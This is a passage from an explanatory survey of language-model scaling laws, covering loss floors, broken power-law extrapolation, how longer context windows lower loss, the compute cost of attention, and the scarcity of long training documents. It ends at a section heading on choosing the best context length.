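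The same reasoning gives an exponent of 0.25 for model size, assuming that a model of limited size stores the most common answers. Dębowski noted that these values are far from the 2020 exponents, which were 0.095 for text and 0.076 for model size. The 2020 exponents describe the total loss, however, while the theory describes only the part above the floor, so the comparison is not quite fair. The corrected Chinchilla exponents do describe that part, but at 0.366 for text and 0.348 for model size they are too high rather than too low. The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for text than for model size. DeepMind's original constants agreed with this, but in the corrected ones the exponent for text is larger, though by less than the margin of error. The theory explains why there should be a power law but does not yet predict its exponent correctly. Dębowski also knew of no derivation of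 the law for compute.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) drops the assumption that the supply of rare facts is endless. It considers data with a finite number of hidden features, M, whose importance falls as a power law from the strongest to the weakest. A simple model learns to use these features from examples. As long as the numbers of parameters and examples are both far below M, the loss follows the familiar power laws, because each new example helps the model learn about one more feature.

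The paper's abstract describes the end of the power law as a plateau, but in the detailed solution the loss falls more steeply. Once both the model and the dataset are larger than M, the loss drops to zero if the training examples contain no noise, because nothing is left to learn. If they contain noise, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of examples. This exponent of 1 is much larger than any measured in language models. Ten times the text would cut the reducible loss to a tenth, compared with to about 43% under the corrected Chinchilla law. In this theory, using up the structure of language would make the remaining reducible loss fall faster, but the floor would not change.

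The loss does plateau in a variant where the learner receives only some of the hidden features. It stops falling once there are more examples than visible features. The team ran the same test on photographs of handwritten sevens and nines, each with 784 pixels, and the loss kept falling well past 784 examples. Evidently the pixels still contained the information needed to keep improving, while the artificial data had lost it.

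It is unclear how much of this applies to text. The theory describes a form of linear regression with unlimited compute and random features, whereas a language model learns its features. Nobody has measured M for text, and Maloney and colleagues wrote that experiments with language models had not yet shown the new behaviour. The theory is most useful as a counterexample to the assumption that scaling laws can end only in a slowdown.

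*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) examines the floor directly. It defines a task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input resolves. No model can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks. More context could remove some of the remaining uncertainty. For example, if a question is about a company's internal rules, somebody could supply the document. Nothing could remove the rest. A request for a moving poem leaves some uncertainty of this kind, because readers disagree about which poems are moving.

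Part of the fitted irreducible loss may therefore be removable by giving the model more context, even though no amount of training would remove it. A model can also be useful when its loss cannot reach zero. For example, two programs that do the same job can use different variable names. A model that cannot predict which names the programmer chose will have some loss on those tokens, but it could still write a correct program every time.

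Majumdar's evidence from benchmarks is weaker than the argument. On most writing benchmarks, the best models' scores had converged well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks they had converged only near it. Scores can level off below the maximum for other reasons, such as mistakes in the answer key or disagreement among graders.

The paper also derives a scaling law in which the larger of two shortfalls, from limited model size or from limited text, sets the reducible loss. The Chinchilla formula adds the two shortfalls, so a larger model always helps a little, whereas in Majumdar's law it doesn't help at all while text is the scarcer resource. The two laws are hard to tell apart when developers increase model size and text in balance, as they normally try to. In both, the loss approaches a fixed floor, and the power law above that floor continues indefinitely.

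### Breaks beyond the measured range

These theories predict quite different futures for the same curve. It could bend gently towards a floor, fall faster, or continue as before. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that can describe all of these. With a single break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is the loss or another measure of error, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. The floor is a, and the curve first approaches it with exponent c₀. Around x = d the exponent changes to c₀ + c₁, so the curve becomes steeper if c₁ is positive and flatter if it is negative. The value of f sets how sudden the change is, with smaller values making it sharper. More breaks need more factors of the same kind.

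The formula predicted results beyond the fitted range better than four simpler formulas on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a public benchmark. Its advantage was smaller for the ordinary loss of language models. It was the most accurate for three of the five models, but a power law plus a constant was already accurate to within about 0.2%. Most of the sharp breaks that Caballero's team discussed were in performance on particular skills.

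One of these was adding four-digit numbers. The team trained a very small model on datasets of different sizes, more than 1,000 times at each size to average out chance. The error fell slowly at first, then much faster from about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from datasets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had run the experiment infinitely many times. Even then, they needed points up to about 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was.

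The formula shows why. Suppose a break will reduce the exponent by 0.1, and the largest run so far is at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the curve at that run is already about 1% above the original power law, which a careful experiment might detect. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the difference is about one part in a trillion. Measurements that precise are impossible, so the data before the break are practically the same as they would be without one, and more runs at the same scale would not help.

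A good fit to known results is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict larger models well. On the runs where the formula in *Skaling* predicted larger models much better than the Chinchilla formula did, the two had fitted the known results almost equally well, accounting for 99.8% and 99.5% of the variation in the loss. Fitting methods can also hide how uncertain a prediction is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most of them produce a single best curve instead of a range of plausible ones. A range would widen with distance from the data, but it could include a sharp break only if the method already allowed for one.

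Kaplan and colleagues got around this difficulty in 2020 by finding a contradiction between two curves. Such an argument can establish that a trend must change beyond the measured range, but not which trend or in which direction. The Chinchilla formula contains no such contradiction, so if its curve breaks sharply at some larger scale, developers will probably find out only by training a model that large.

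## How much a longer context length lowers the loss

The Chinchilla formula has no term for context length, so its irreducible loss includes any loss that text outside the window would have removed. A longer context can therefore lower the irreducible loss. The size of the reduction depends on the kind of text, and the model also needs data to learn to use the extra context.

### Loss at each position in a passage

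In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues showed how the loss falls from the first token of the window to the 1,024th in models of different sizes. Larger models had a lower loss at the end of the window. Their loss also fell faster over the first few tokens, which suggests that they need less text to recognise a pattern. The loss improved steadily with model size at every token except the first, where a model has no earlier text to use and can do little more than learn which tokens are common. The team also followed one model through training and found that it learned to use nearby text before distant text.

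Kaplan and colleagues also trained some models with a context of only 8 tokens. On the first few tokens of a passage, even modest models of this kind could beat the largest ones trained with 1,024. The researchers explained that a model with a short context can devote all its capacity to those tokens. With a 1,024-token context, the first eight positions make up less than 1% of the window and barely affect the average loss, so training puts little weight on them. The team was cautious about what this meant for longer windows, mentioning "potential benefits (or lack thereof)", but expected much larger models trained on large contexts to improve further.

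They did not know whether the loss falls with position because of the nature of language or the design of the network. Henighan and colleagues found the same pattern, a power law plus a constant, across successive frames of video. They did not find it in images, where the loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre. The video and image models had essentially the same design, so the pattern must depend on the data, and a gain from longer context on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Henighan and colleagues' smallest models, with about 10,000 parameters, did worse than the trend when they had to handle 3,072 or 4,096 tokens at once, and the team suspected that the length was the reason.

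Measurements of how context length affects loss can refer to the loss at the last position in the window or to the average over all positions, which the 2020 scaling laws use. A longer window lowers the average even if distant text is useless. Suppose text more than 1,024 tokens back never helps. The loss at the last position is then the same for windows of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. But cutting a book into pieces of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024 halves the number of tokens that come just after a cut, where the model has little earlier text to use, and so halves the extra loss those tokens add to the average.

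If distant text does help, the average loss over the window and the loss at the last position fall at the same rate, but the average is higher. If the loss at position n exceeds its eventual value by an amount proportional to n^−β, with β below 1, the average excess over a long window is about 1/(1 − β) times the excess at the last position, or about twice as large when β = 0.5.

### A fitted law for longer windows

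Researchers at Meta fitted a curve to much longer windows in 2023. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, took Meta's Llama 2 models and trained them on another 400 billion tokens in long sequences. The sequences had 32,768 tokens for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 16,384 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The loss followed

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ,

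where c is the context length and each model has its own constants. The constant γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context. It includes whatever the model has failed to learn, so it is not the entropy of text.

For the largest model, each doubling of the context length reduced the part of the loss above γ to about 0.7 of its previous value, which makes β about 0.51. For example, if γ were 1.70 nats and the loss 1.80, one doubling would lower the loss to 1.77 and a second to about 1.75. Larger models had a larger β, so each doubling removed a larger share of their loss above γ. The loss was still falling at 32,768 tokens, the longest context measured.

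A model can only benefit from distant text if its design lets it. Llama 2 keeps track of word order with rotary position encoding, which weakens the connection between two tokens as the distance between them grows. With the original setting, a model asked to repeat the first sentence of its input could not reach back more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long sequences. Xiong and colleagues changed one constant so that the connection weakened more slowly. On passages of 32,768 tokens, this lowered the loss by 0.035 nats for books, 0.008 for Wikipedia and 0.005 for web pages from Common Crawl. (They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For books it fell from 6.548 to 6.323.)

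These differences let us estimate how far a much longer context would lower the loss. Suppose the model in the original setting could not use anything more than 5,000 tokens back. The 0.035 nats would then be the gain on books from extending the context from 5,000 tokens to 32,768. If each doubling removes 30% of the context-dependent loss, that extension removes 62% of it, so the context-dependent loss was about 0.056 nats at 5,000 tokens and 0.089 at 2,048. Extending the context from 2,048 tokens to 131,072 takes six doublings, which would leave 0.7^6, or 12%, of the 0.089 nats and so lower the loss by about 0.08 nats.

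The table compares this with the gain from ten times the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss was 0.175 nats at GPT-3's compute budget and 0.084 at GPT-4's, and ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

| Change | Estimated fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Context from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens, books | 0.08 |
| Context from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens, Wikipedia | 0.02 |
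| Context from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens, web pages | 0.01 |
| Ten times GPT-3's compute, 2020 law | 0.19 |
| Ten times GPT-3's compute, corrected Chinchilla law | 0.06 |
| Ten times GPT-4's compute, corrected Chinchilla law | 0.03 |

Under the corrected law, making the context 64 times longer lowers the loss on books somewhat more than a tenfold increase in compute does. On web pages, it lowers the loss less than half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would at GPT-4's budget. The gain from compute shrinks as budgets grow, so a longer context becomes relatively more attractive for large models. Lengthening the context also has diminishing returns. A second 64-fold extension, to 8.4 million tokens, would lower the loss on books by only about another 0.01 nats.

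These estimates are rough. Some distant information probably still reached the model in the original setting, which would make the true gain larger. The last two doublings are beyond the measured range, and the rows for compute come from laws fitted to other text. The estimate for books depends less on the exponent, because the measured difference already covers part of the range. It would still be about 0.08 nats if each doubling removed only 17% of the context-dependent loss, as the exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues measured on Wikipedia articles implies.

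More recent work treats the ability to use distant text as a separate quantity with its own scaling law. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) measures it with LongPPL, a perplexity calculated on the tokens that distant text helps to predict, and fits

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C,

where D_s is the number of tokens the model has read in short sequences and D_l the number in long ones. The first fit used 75 training configurations at three model sizes, and the researchers tested it on 25 more at a larger size. They later extrapolated to a model more than three times larger than any used for fitting, but they describe the formula as a law for a finite range.

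Because the terms are separate, a larger model cannot remove the loss that comes from too little training on long sequences. But the formula has no term for context length, so it predicts how well a model will learn to use a given context length, not how much a longer one would help. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also fits LongPPL and ordinary loss separately for each network design, so a design can scale well on one measure and badly on the other.

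### When a longer context raises the loss

A longer context can never raise the lowest achievable loss, because a perfect predictor can ignore text that does not help. If a real model does worse with a longer context, it has failed to learn how to use it. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by dividing the loss into the entropy and divergence described earlier. The entropy is the lowest achievable loss for a given context, and the divergence is the amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds it.

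They estimated the lowest achievable loss with well-trained models and found that it falls roughly as C₀ + C/l^γ, where l is the context length in tokens and γ is now an exponent. They write the gap between a model's loss and this minimum as a constant plus A(l)/D^α(l), where D is the amount of training text. The exponent α gets smaller as the context grows, so a model with a longer context learns more slowly from each additional training token.

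The argument for a smaller exponent is that a longer context can differ from other contexts in more independent ways, so the model has to learn a function of more variables. If examples are a tenth of a unit apart, covering a line one unit long takes about ten of them, and filling a cube one unit on each side takes about a thousand. In earlier theories of scaling, the exponent for data is inversely proportional to the number of such variables.

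As evidence that longer contexts carry more information, Shi and colleagues varied the context length and estimated the entropy of the final internal states of three models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The loss fell almost in a straight line as this entropy rose, with correlations of about −0.99 or stronger, after they excluded three outliers at very short contexts for one model. This supports their account of the lowest achievable loss, but the claim about the shortfall needs a different test because it concerns how models learn.

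For that test, they took the smallest GPT-2 design, removed half of its layers to save memory, and trained it from scratch at various context lengths on 200, 250, 300, 350, 500 or 750 million tokens of web text. Each run continued until the loss on held-out text began to rise. For every amount of text, the loss fell as the context grew, then rose again. With more text, the lowest loss came at a longer context.

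The experiment shows that a long context can do harm when there is little training text. It is a poor guide to the best context length for a large model, because Llama 3 405B was trained on about 20,000 times as much text as the largest of these runs. If the best length keeps growing with the amount of text, it could be far longer at that scale.

In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the distance over which a model can use context also grows with the amount of text. They found that links between tokens weaken with distance n as n^−0.88 in simple stories and n^−0.94 in Wikipedia articles. Doubling the usable distance therefore takes 2^(2 × 0.88), or 3.4, times as much text for the stories and 3.7 times as much for the articles. In their experiments, the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens.

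Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, propose a reason why more text might not help. A model can answer a question from its parameters or from its context. If the answer is usually in the context during training, the model can lower its loss by looking it up, so training does less to store the answer in the parameters. The model then does badly when the context is missing.

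They tested this on models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters, training each on 10 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, a public library of old books. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer window would contain more of the same book. At every model size, results improved with context length up to a point and then declined. The best length was about 8,192 tokens for predicting text and about 2,048 for language-understanding tests and multiple-choice questions.

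None of these tests gave the models any text beyond the question or passage itself, so a model trained on very long windows could not use its main advantage. The decline therefore does not show that such a model predicts the end of a book badly when it has read the rest. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test inputs. The runs used equal numbers of tokens but unequal compute, because attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, takes more compute over longer windows. The models with the longest windows did worse even with this extra compute. With equal compute, they would have trained on less text and would probably have fallen further behind.

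The best evidence for their explanation comes from fine-tuning, a short later stage of training. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, and placed eight documents before every question. Depending on the run, eight, four or none of these documents were on the subject of the exam. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test also supplied helpful documents, but they did worse when it supplied none and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. Every run used eight documents, so the amount of context cannot explain the difference.

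They then fine-tuned only parts of three smaller models. Training only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research linked to stored knowledge, made the models more robust without documents. Training only the attention layers made them better at using helpful documents but also more vulnerable to misleading ones. In pretraining, too, longer context windows shifted the updates towards the attention layers.

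This supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism caused the decline in pretraining. Shi and colleagues' account also predicts a best length, but the two explanations differ on what would happen with more text. If the models had too little text to learn long contexts, the best length should rise with the number of training tokens. If they had learned to rely on the context, more text might not help with short questions. Uzunoglu and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, but their runs can't separate them because all of them used 10 billion tokens.

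### Would longer sequences have moved the 2020 limit?

Jones suggested that the 1,024-token sequences explain the limit of 10,000 PF-days. For that to be true, a longer context would have to lower the 2020 data curve further than the 2020 compute curve, rather than lower both equally. It could do this by changing the curves' exponents or by helping the model learn more from each token.

The available measurements give little sign that a longer context length changes the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models with several context lengths on growing amounts of text. Their theory predicted that the reducible loss would fall as D^−0.185 for the stories and D^−0.141 for the articles, whatever the context length. The measured curves had a common slope over a broad range. Pearce and Song's results from tiny models suggest the same.

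The theory gives some support to a different form of Jones's idea. It implies that the data curve flattens once the usable distance reaches the context length, so a longer window would postpone the flattening. This is close to what Jones meant by the information content of 1,024-token strings. But the 2020 limit came from two straight curves crossing, not from one of them flattening.

The flattening would also come late, because extending the usable distance from 32 tokens to 1,024 would take 450 to 680 times as much text at the measured rates. That is a long extrapolation, and the links in Wikipedia articles follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens.

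The results of Shi and colleagues are more favourable to Jones. The best context length rose as the training data grew from 200 to 750 million tokens, so the additional text must have lowered the loss more for long contexts than for short ones. A longer context therefore made the data curve steeper in nats over that range, which is the direction Jones needed. Shi and colleagues did not measure a compute curve, so it is unclear whether a longer context would have steepened that curve more than the data curve.

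The books experiment of Uzunoglu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models learn more from each token when the context is longer. Models trained on the same 10 billion tokens improved even on short inputs as the context grew to 2,048 tokens, or to 8,192 for text prediction. Kaplan's context was only 1,024 tokens, so a somewhat longer one might well have let the models learn more from the same text. However, part of the improvement in the books experiment could be due to the extra compute. The experiment also used only one amount of text, so it cannot show whether the slope changed.

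However, Xiong and colleagues found that larger models benefit from context at a faster rate. If their loss also falls by more nats, longer sequences would help most at the upper end of the compute curve, where the models are largest, and make the curve steeper. The 2020 data curve was fitted to a single small model, so it would not have changed in the same way. Longer sequences would then have brought the crossing closer.

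By the estimate above, extending the context from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens would lower the loss by about 1% for web pages, the kind of text that Kaplan's team used, and 6% for books. Under the most favourable assumption, where the data curve receives the whole gain and the compute curve none, the crossing would move out by a factor of about 1.4 for web pages and 10 for books. By comparison, Grok 4's training compute was 580 times the limit.

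None of these studies fit both curves at two or more context lengths on the same text, which would be necessary to settle the question. The evidence favours a narrower version of Jones's conjecture. Longer sequences lower the loss, and 1,024 tokens was probably too short to get the most from the training text, but the predicted breakdown came mainly from how compute was divided between model size and the amount of text.

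### How well models use long inputs

A model may predict long passages well but still be unable to use them to do a task. Xiong and colleagues compared their 70-billion-parameter model with the original on questions about long documents, allowing prompts of up to 16,384 tokens. The original model could read only part of the longer documents. Accuracy on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, rose from 53.0% to 79.7%. Scores on three other tests of question answering and summarising rose by about 5 to 8 points.

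Some of the improvement must have had causes other than longer context, because the new model also did better on short tests. Its score on MMLU rose from 68.9% to 71.7%, which the team attributed to additional training compute and new data. But scores on the long tasks also rose steadily as the team let the same model use longer prompts, which additional training cannot explain.

In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between how much text a model can accept and how much it can use. They tested Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose context length had been extended by brief extra training, on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. The table gives the larger model's accuracy; 4k means 4,096 tokens.

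| Context limit | 4k input | 8k input | 16k input | 32k input | 64k input | 128k input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 87% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32k | 85% | 73% | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 64k | 86% | 73% | 61% | 51% | 28% | 0% |
| 128k | 82% | 68% | 59% | 48% | 45% | 16% |

Accuracy fell as the input grew and was lowest when the input filled the context window. Models did better when the window was much longer than the input. On 32k-token inputs, the model with a 64k window got 51% right, compared with 38% for the model with a 32k window. Extending the window to 128k used only about 3.4 billion tokens of extra training, less than 0.2% of the original amount, so the poor results may be due more to the training than to long contexts in general. These models also date from 2023, so their results don't show what newer models can do.

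Montgomery and colleagues also fitted a law for performance on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. It multiplies a term that rises with training compute by a term that rises with prompt length. Both terms level off, and the law includes a penalty for prompts that exceed the model's limit. Because the terms multiply, a model trained with little compute gains little from a longer prompt. The researchers lengthened the prompts by adding up to 511 worked examples. The first few helped most, and the benefit levelled off more slowly in arithmetic than in the other tasks.

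On the models used for fitting, the average error was 1 percentage point for arithmetic, 4 for common-sense questions and less than 1 for translation. On five other models, 13 of the 15 predictions were within 7 points, but one was off by 26. The law describes how much additional examples of a task help, which may differ from how much a longer document helps.

Newer models can also do worse with more text. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3 models different amounts of the input in RULER tasks and found that, on three of the tasks, most of the models did best with less than the full input. They then changed a question-answering task to make the relevant paragraph more likely to be near the end. The best input length became shorter as they favoured the end more strongly. A model that reads further back is more likely to find the answer, but it also has to handle more irrelevant text.

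In another example, the model needed two separate facts from the text to answer a question. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the answer well only when its context reached back to the more distant fact. With only the nearer fact in context, its prediction was hardly better than with neither. A longer context can therefore bring almost no benefit on a single question until it includes every fact needed, even though the average loss over many passages falls smoothly.

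## What longer contexts cost in computation and data

By the estimates above, extending the context from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats on web pages and 0.08 on books. This reduction has to be weighed against the extra computation that a longer context takes for every token. A longer context also helps only if the training text includes documents long enough to use it.

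### How the cost of attention grows

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. In every layer, a process called attention compares the current token with each earlier token in the window, scores how relevant each one is, and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. The second token in a window has one earlier token to compare with, and the thousandth has 999. A window of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons in each layer, and doubling the window quadruples them.

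The rest of the work consists of multiplying each token's list by the model's parameters, which costs the same however long the context is. To see when attention matters, one has to compare the two. Kaplan and colleagues gave a formula for the operations needed to process one token:

operations per token = 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width.

The 2N is the work done with the parameters, and the other term is attention. Comparing two tokens takes about 2 × width operations, and mixing in the earlier token's information takes about as many again. On average a token has half a window of text before it, so each layer needs 2 × context length × width. In the standard design, N is 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by 2N gives

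attention / everything else = context length / (12 × width).

Training triples the computation for both parts, so their ratio stays the same. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so full attention would take as much computation as everything else at a context length of 147,456 tokens. The table shows the ratio at four context lengths for GPT-3 and the narrower GPT-2.

| Context length (tokens) | GPT-2's width (1,600) | GPT-3's width (12,288) |
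|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 8,192 | 43% | 5.6% |
| 131,072 | 6.8 times | 89% |
| 1,048,576 | 55 times | 7.1 times |

Wider models make a given context relatively cheaper because the work done by the parameters grows with the square of the width, while attention grows only in proportion to it. The number of layers cancels out. Kaplan's team left attention out of its compute estimates, which was reasonable for most of its models. In the small ones, with a width of 128, attention over 1,024 tokens would have added 67%. (That is another undercount of small models' compute, though at this size a much smaller one than leaving out the output layer.)

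The compute used for attention grows with the square of the context length within a single window. A training run has a fixed number of tokens, so longer windows mean fewer windows, and over the whole run the compute used for attention grows only in proportion to the context length. At GPT-3's width, training on the same text would take 1.9 times as much compute with a context of 131,072 tokens as with 2,048, and 8 times as much with 1,048,576.

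### Short sequences first, long ones late

Developers avoid most of the extra computation and data by using long sequences only near the end of pretraining. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that 8,192 tokens is still the most common window for the main stage. For example, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model whose context reaches a million tokens. It lists 10 trillion tokens of general training, 1 trillion of more strictly filtered text, and a final 0.9 trillion to lengthen the context. The last stage also added text about reasoning and using software tools, so some of those tokens had other purposes.

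If a model of GPT-3's width did the same and used long sequences for only 7.5% of its tokens, extending the context from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens would add about 6.5% to its training compute, compared with 86% if it used long sequences throughout. Extending the context to a million tokens would add about 50%, even with long sequences still limited to 7.5% of tokens.

Other developers lengthen the context in steps. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model trained mainly on 4,096-token sequences, then on 32,768, then on 131,072. At each step, developers usually adjust the rotary position encoding, as Meta did with Llama 2. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes four phases of training for a Swiss open model, with sequences growing from about 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. Each time the sequences doubled in length, the developers halved the number in a batch, so every update still used the same amount of text.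 Experiments can use far less training. *PolicyLong* (2026) extends the context of a 3-billion-parameter model from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens by training on only 4 billion tokens.

Delaying long contexts until later in training loses little, because a model learns to use nearby text before distant text, as both Kaplan and colleagues and Scheibner and colleagues observed. Using long contexts earlier would add computation for comparisons with distant tokens that the model could not yet use.

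Extending the context late in training can weaken a model's other skills, however. AMD trained its Instella-MoE model on 7.1 trillion tokens before extending the context from 4,096 tokens to 65,536. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of extension, both at the full length. The first used about 194 billion tokens of long text. The second changed the mixture of text to restore skills in mathematics, code and reasoning, which can get worse during the first. Uzunoglu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two other model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions, with 128,000 tokens for Phi-3 and 65,000 for OLMo 3, consistently scored below the short-context versions on standard benchmarks, although they had trained on more text.

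A model's advertised context length may also exceed the longest sequence it was trained on, and only the training length enters the compute formula. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, distinguishes the longest input a model accepts from the lengths it was trained on and the lengths it can use effectively. *TuringLLM* reports tests at 512,000 tokens on a model whose longest training sequences had 131,072.

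### Cheaper forms of attention

If even a short training stage at a million tokens increases total computation by half, developers need a form of attention that takes less computation. One option is sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined two versions in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The first merges the stored information about each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry and uses only the most relevant entries. It also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed, so the model doesn't lose nearby detail. The second merges much larger groups and uses all the resulting entries.

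With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored context. V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention, so the saving over full attention would be greater. DeepSeek's next version, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 40 layers, none of which uses full attention. The first two attend only to nearby tokens, and the rest use a newer kind of compressed sparse attention.

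We can't tell from these savings whether the loss keeps falling as the context grows to a million tokens, which is what matters for a scaling law. DeepSeek says that V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with inputs that long. That is encouraging, but a model can find a fact in a long document without predicting the document's text any better.

Recurrent layers drop the comparisons altogether. They keep a memory of fixed size and update it after every token, so the computation per token stays the same regardless of context length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a recurrent design called xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. With a context of 8,192 tokens, xLSTM had the lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. Several of the researchers work for a company that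 develops xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful.

The result doesn't show whether a recurrent model benefits from very long contexts. Beck's team also trained models at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, but their losses can't be compared across lengths because a longer window admits longer documents, which changes the text. A recurrent model's memory also has a fixed size, so it must eventually discard something. In principle, test-time training makes better use of this memory by turning it into a small neural network. The model trains this network on the text as it reads, storing what it has read in the network's parameters. The computation per token again stays constant, but the memory's capacity is still finite.

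Most developers compromise by mixing the two kinds of layer. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear attention layers, which work much like recurrent ones, for each layer of full attention. That divides the quadratic part of the computation by four. With this mix, attention in a model of GPT-3's width would begin to use more computation than the rest of the model at about 590,000 tokens.

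OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' designs, but Epoch AI measured how long the models take to begin answering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to the delay at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added about 0.13 seconds at either length. Anthropic has apparently removed most of the quadratic cost from that model. OpenAI may also be reducing this cost, since the quadratic part of the delay was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol. This evidence is indirect, because delays also depend on the companies' servers.

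A developer can also keep full attention but reduce its computation by using fewer attention "heads", each of which makes its own comparisons. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) tested designs with fewer heads and used the savings to train on more text. One of them matched the loss of the comparison model with 88% less memory and 83% less computation.

The same study has one of the few direct measurements of how loss changes with context in different models. Beyond about 8,000 tokens, the relative gap in loss between larger and smaller models stayed the same to within 1%, so lengthening the context helped them all about equally. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit at a faster rate. But 1% of a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.025 nats, not far below the 0.035 nats that Meta gained on books, so a 1% margin could easily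 hide a real difference between large and small models.

### Few documents are long enough

Reducing the computation that attention needs does not increase the supply of long documents. Freeburg gives a median length of 244 tokens for documents in one web collection and 77,297 for those in a collection of books. *Moby-Dick* is about 285,000 tokens long, so it has to be split into 35 pieces to fit a context window of 8,192 tokens. Matching its length would take more than 1,100 typical web pages.

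Books have also become scarcer in published training collections. They made up about 15% of the Pile in 2020 and 4.5% of the text for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. By 2024 they were 0.2% of Dolma, a large open collection, and its latest version has no separate source of books.

Long documents are easier to make from code, because the files in a project belong together and developers can join them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) shows how uneven the supply is. To extend the model's context to a million tokens, the developers collected 188.5 billion tokens and tried to spread them evenly over nine lengths, from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The two shortest groups had almost no code, since joining files had made most of it longer. The group for 256,000 tokens had no web pages or German text, and several of the groups at the extremes were sparse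 or empty. The team stopped after 2,000 updates because the loss was no longer improving. This might be because suitable documents were scarce or because the model had already learned what it could.

Developers fill long windows by placing many short documents one after another. The extra text leaves the conditional entropy almost unchanged, because a page about gardening barely helps predict the next word of an unrelated page about tax. A window of 131,072 tokens would hold about 540 web pages of median length. With full attention, the model would compare each token with an average of 65,536 earlier ones, only about 120 of which would come from the same page.

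Many developers therefore block attention between documents. This also saves computation. Training *Apertus 1.5* at 131,072 tokens took roughly as much computation as training its predecessor at 65,536. Both the added computation and the benefit of a longer window then come from the few documents long enough to use it.

The length of the training documents matters for Jones's idea about the 2020 limit. Kaplan and colleagues used 20.3 million web documents totaling 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1,130 tokens per document, so their 1,024-token window was already nearly as long as the average document. Some documents were much longer, but much of the extra text in a wider window would have come from unrelated pages. Doubling the sequence length would not have had much effect without different text.

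Length alone doesn't guarantee that distant text is useful. Freeburg points out that chapter headings mark where new parts begin, so a model doesn't have to infer this from thousands of tokens of story. In tests on five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, deleting headings made the prose after them harder to predict. Freeburg proposes training on books with and without their headings, so that models have to practise the inference. That this would improve their use of long contexts is still a conjecture.

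The other response to the shortage is to create long examples artificially. For *Apertus 1.5*, the developers inserted questions and answers into long documents, choosing questions whose answers a program can check. They were especially short of documents with images, and only the 262,000-token phase had enough naturally long ones. These tasks train a model to find facts far back in its input, which ordinary text rarely requires. They probably do less to reduce the loss on ordinary prose, because an inserted question doesn't show how a long story or argument develops.

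### The best context length for a fixed budget

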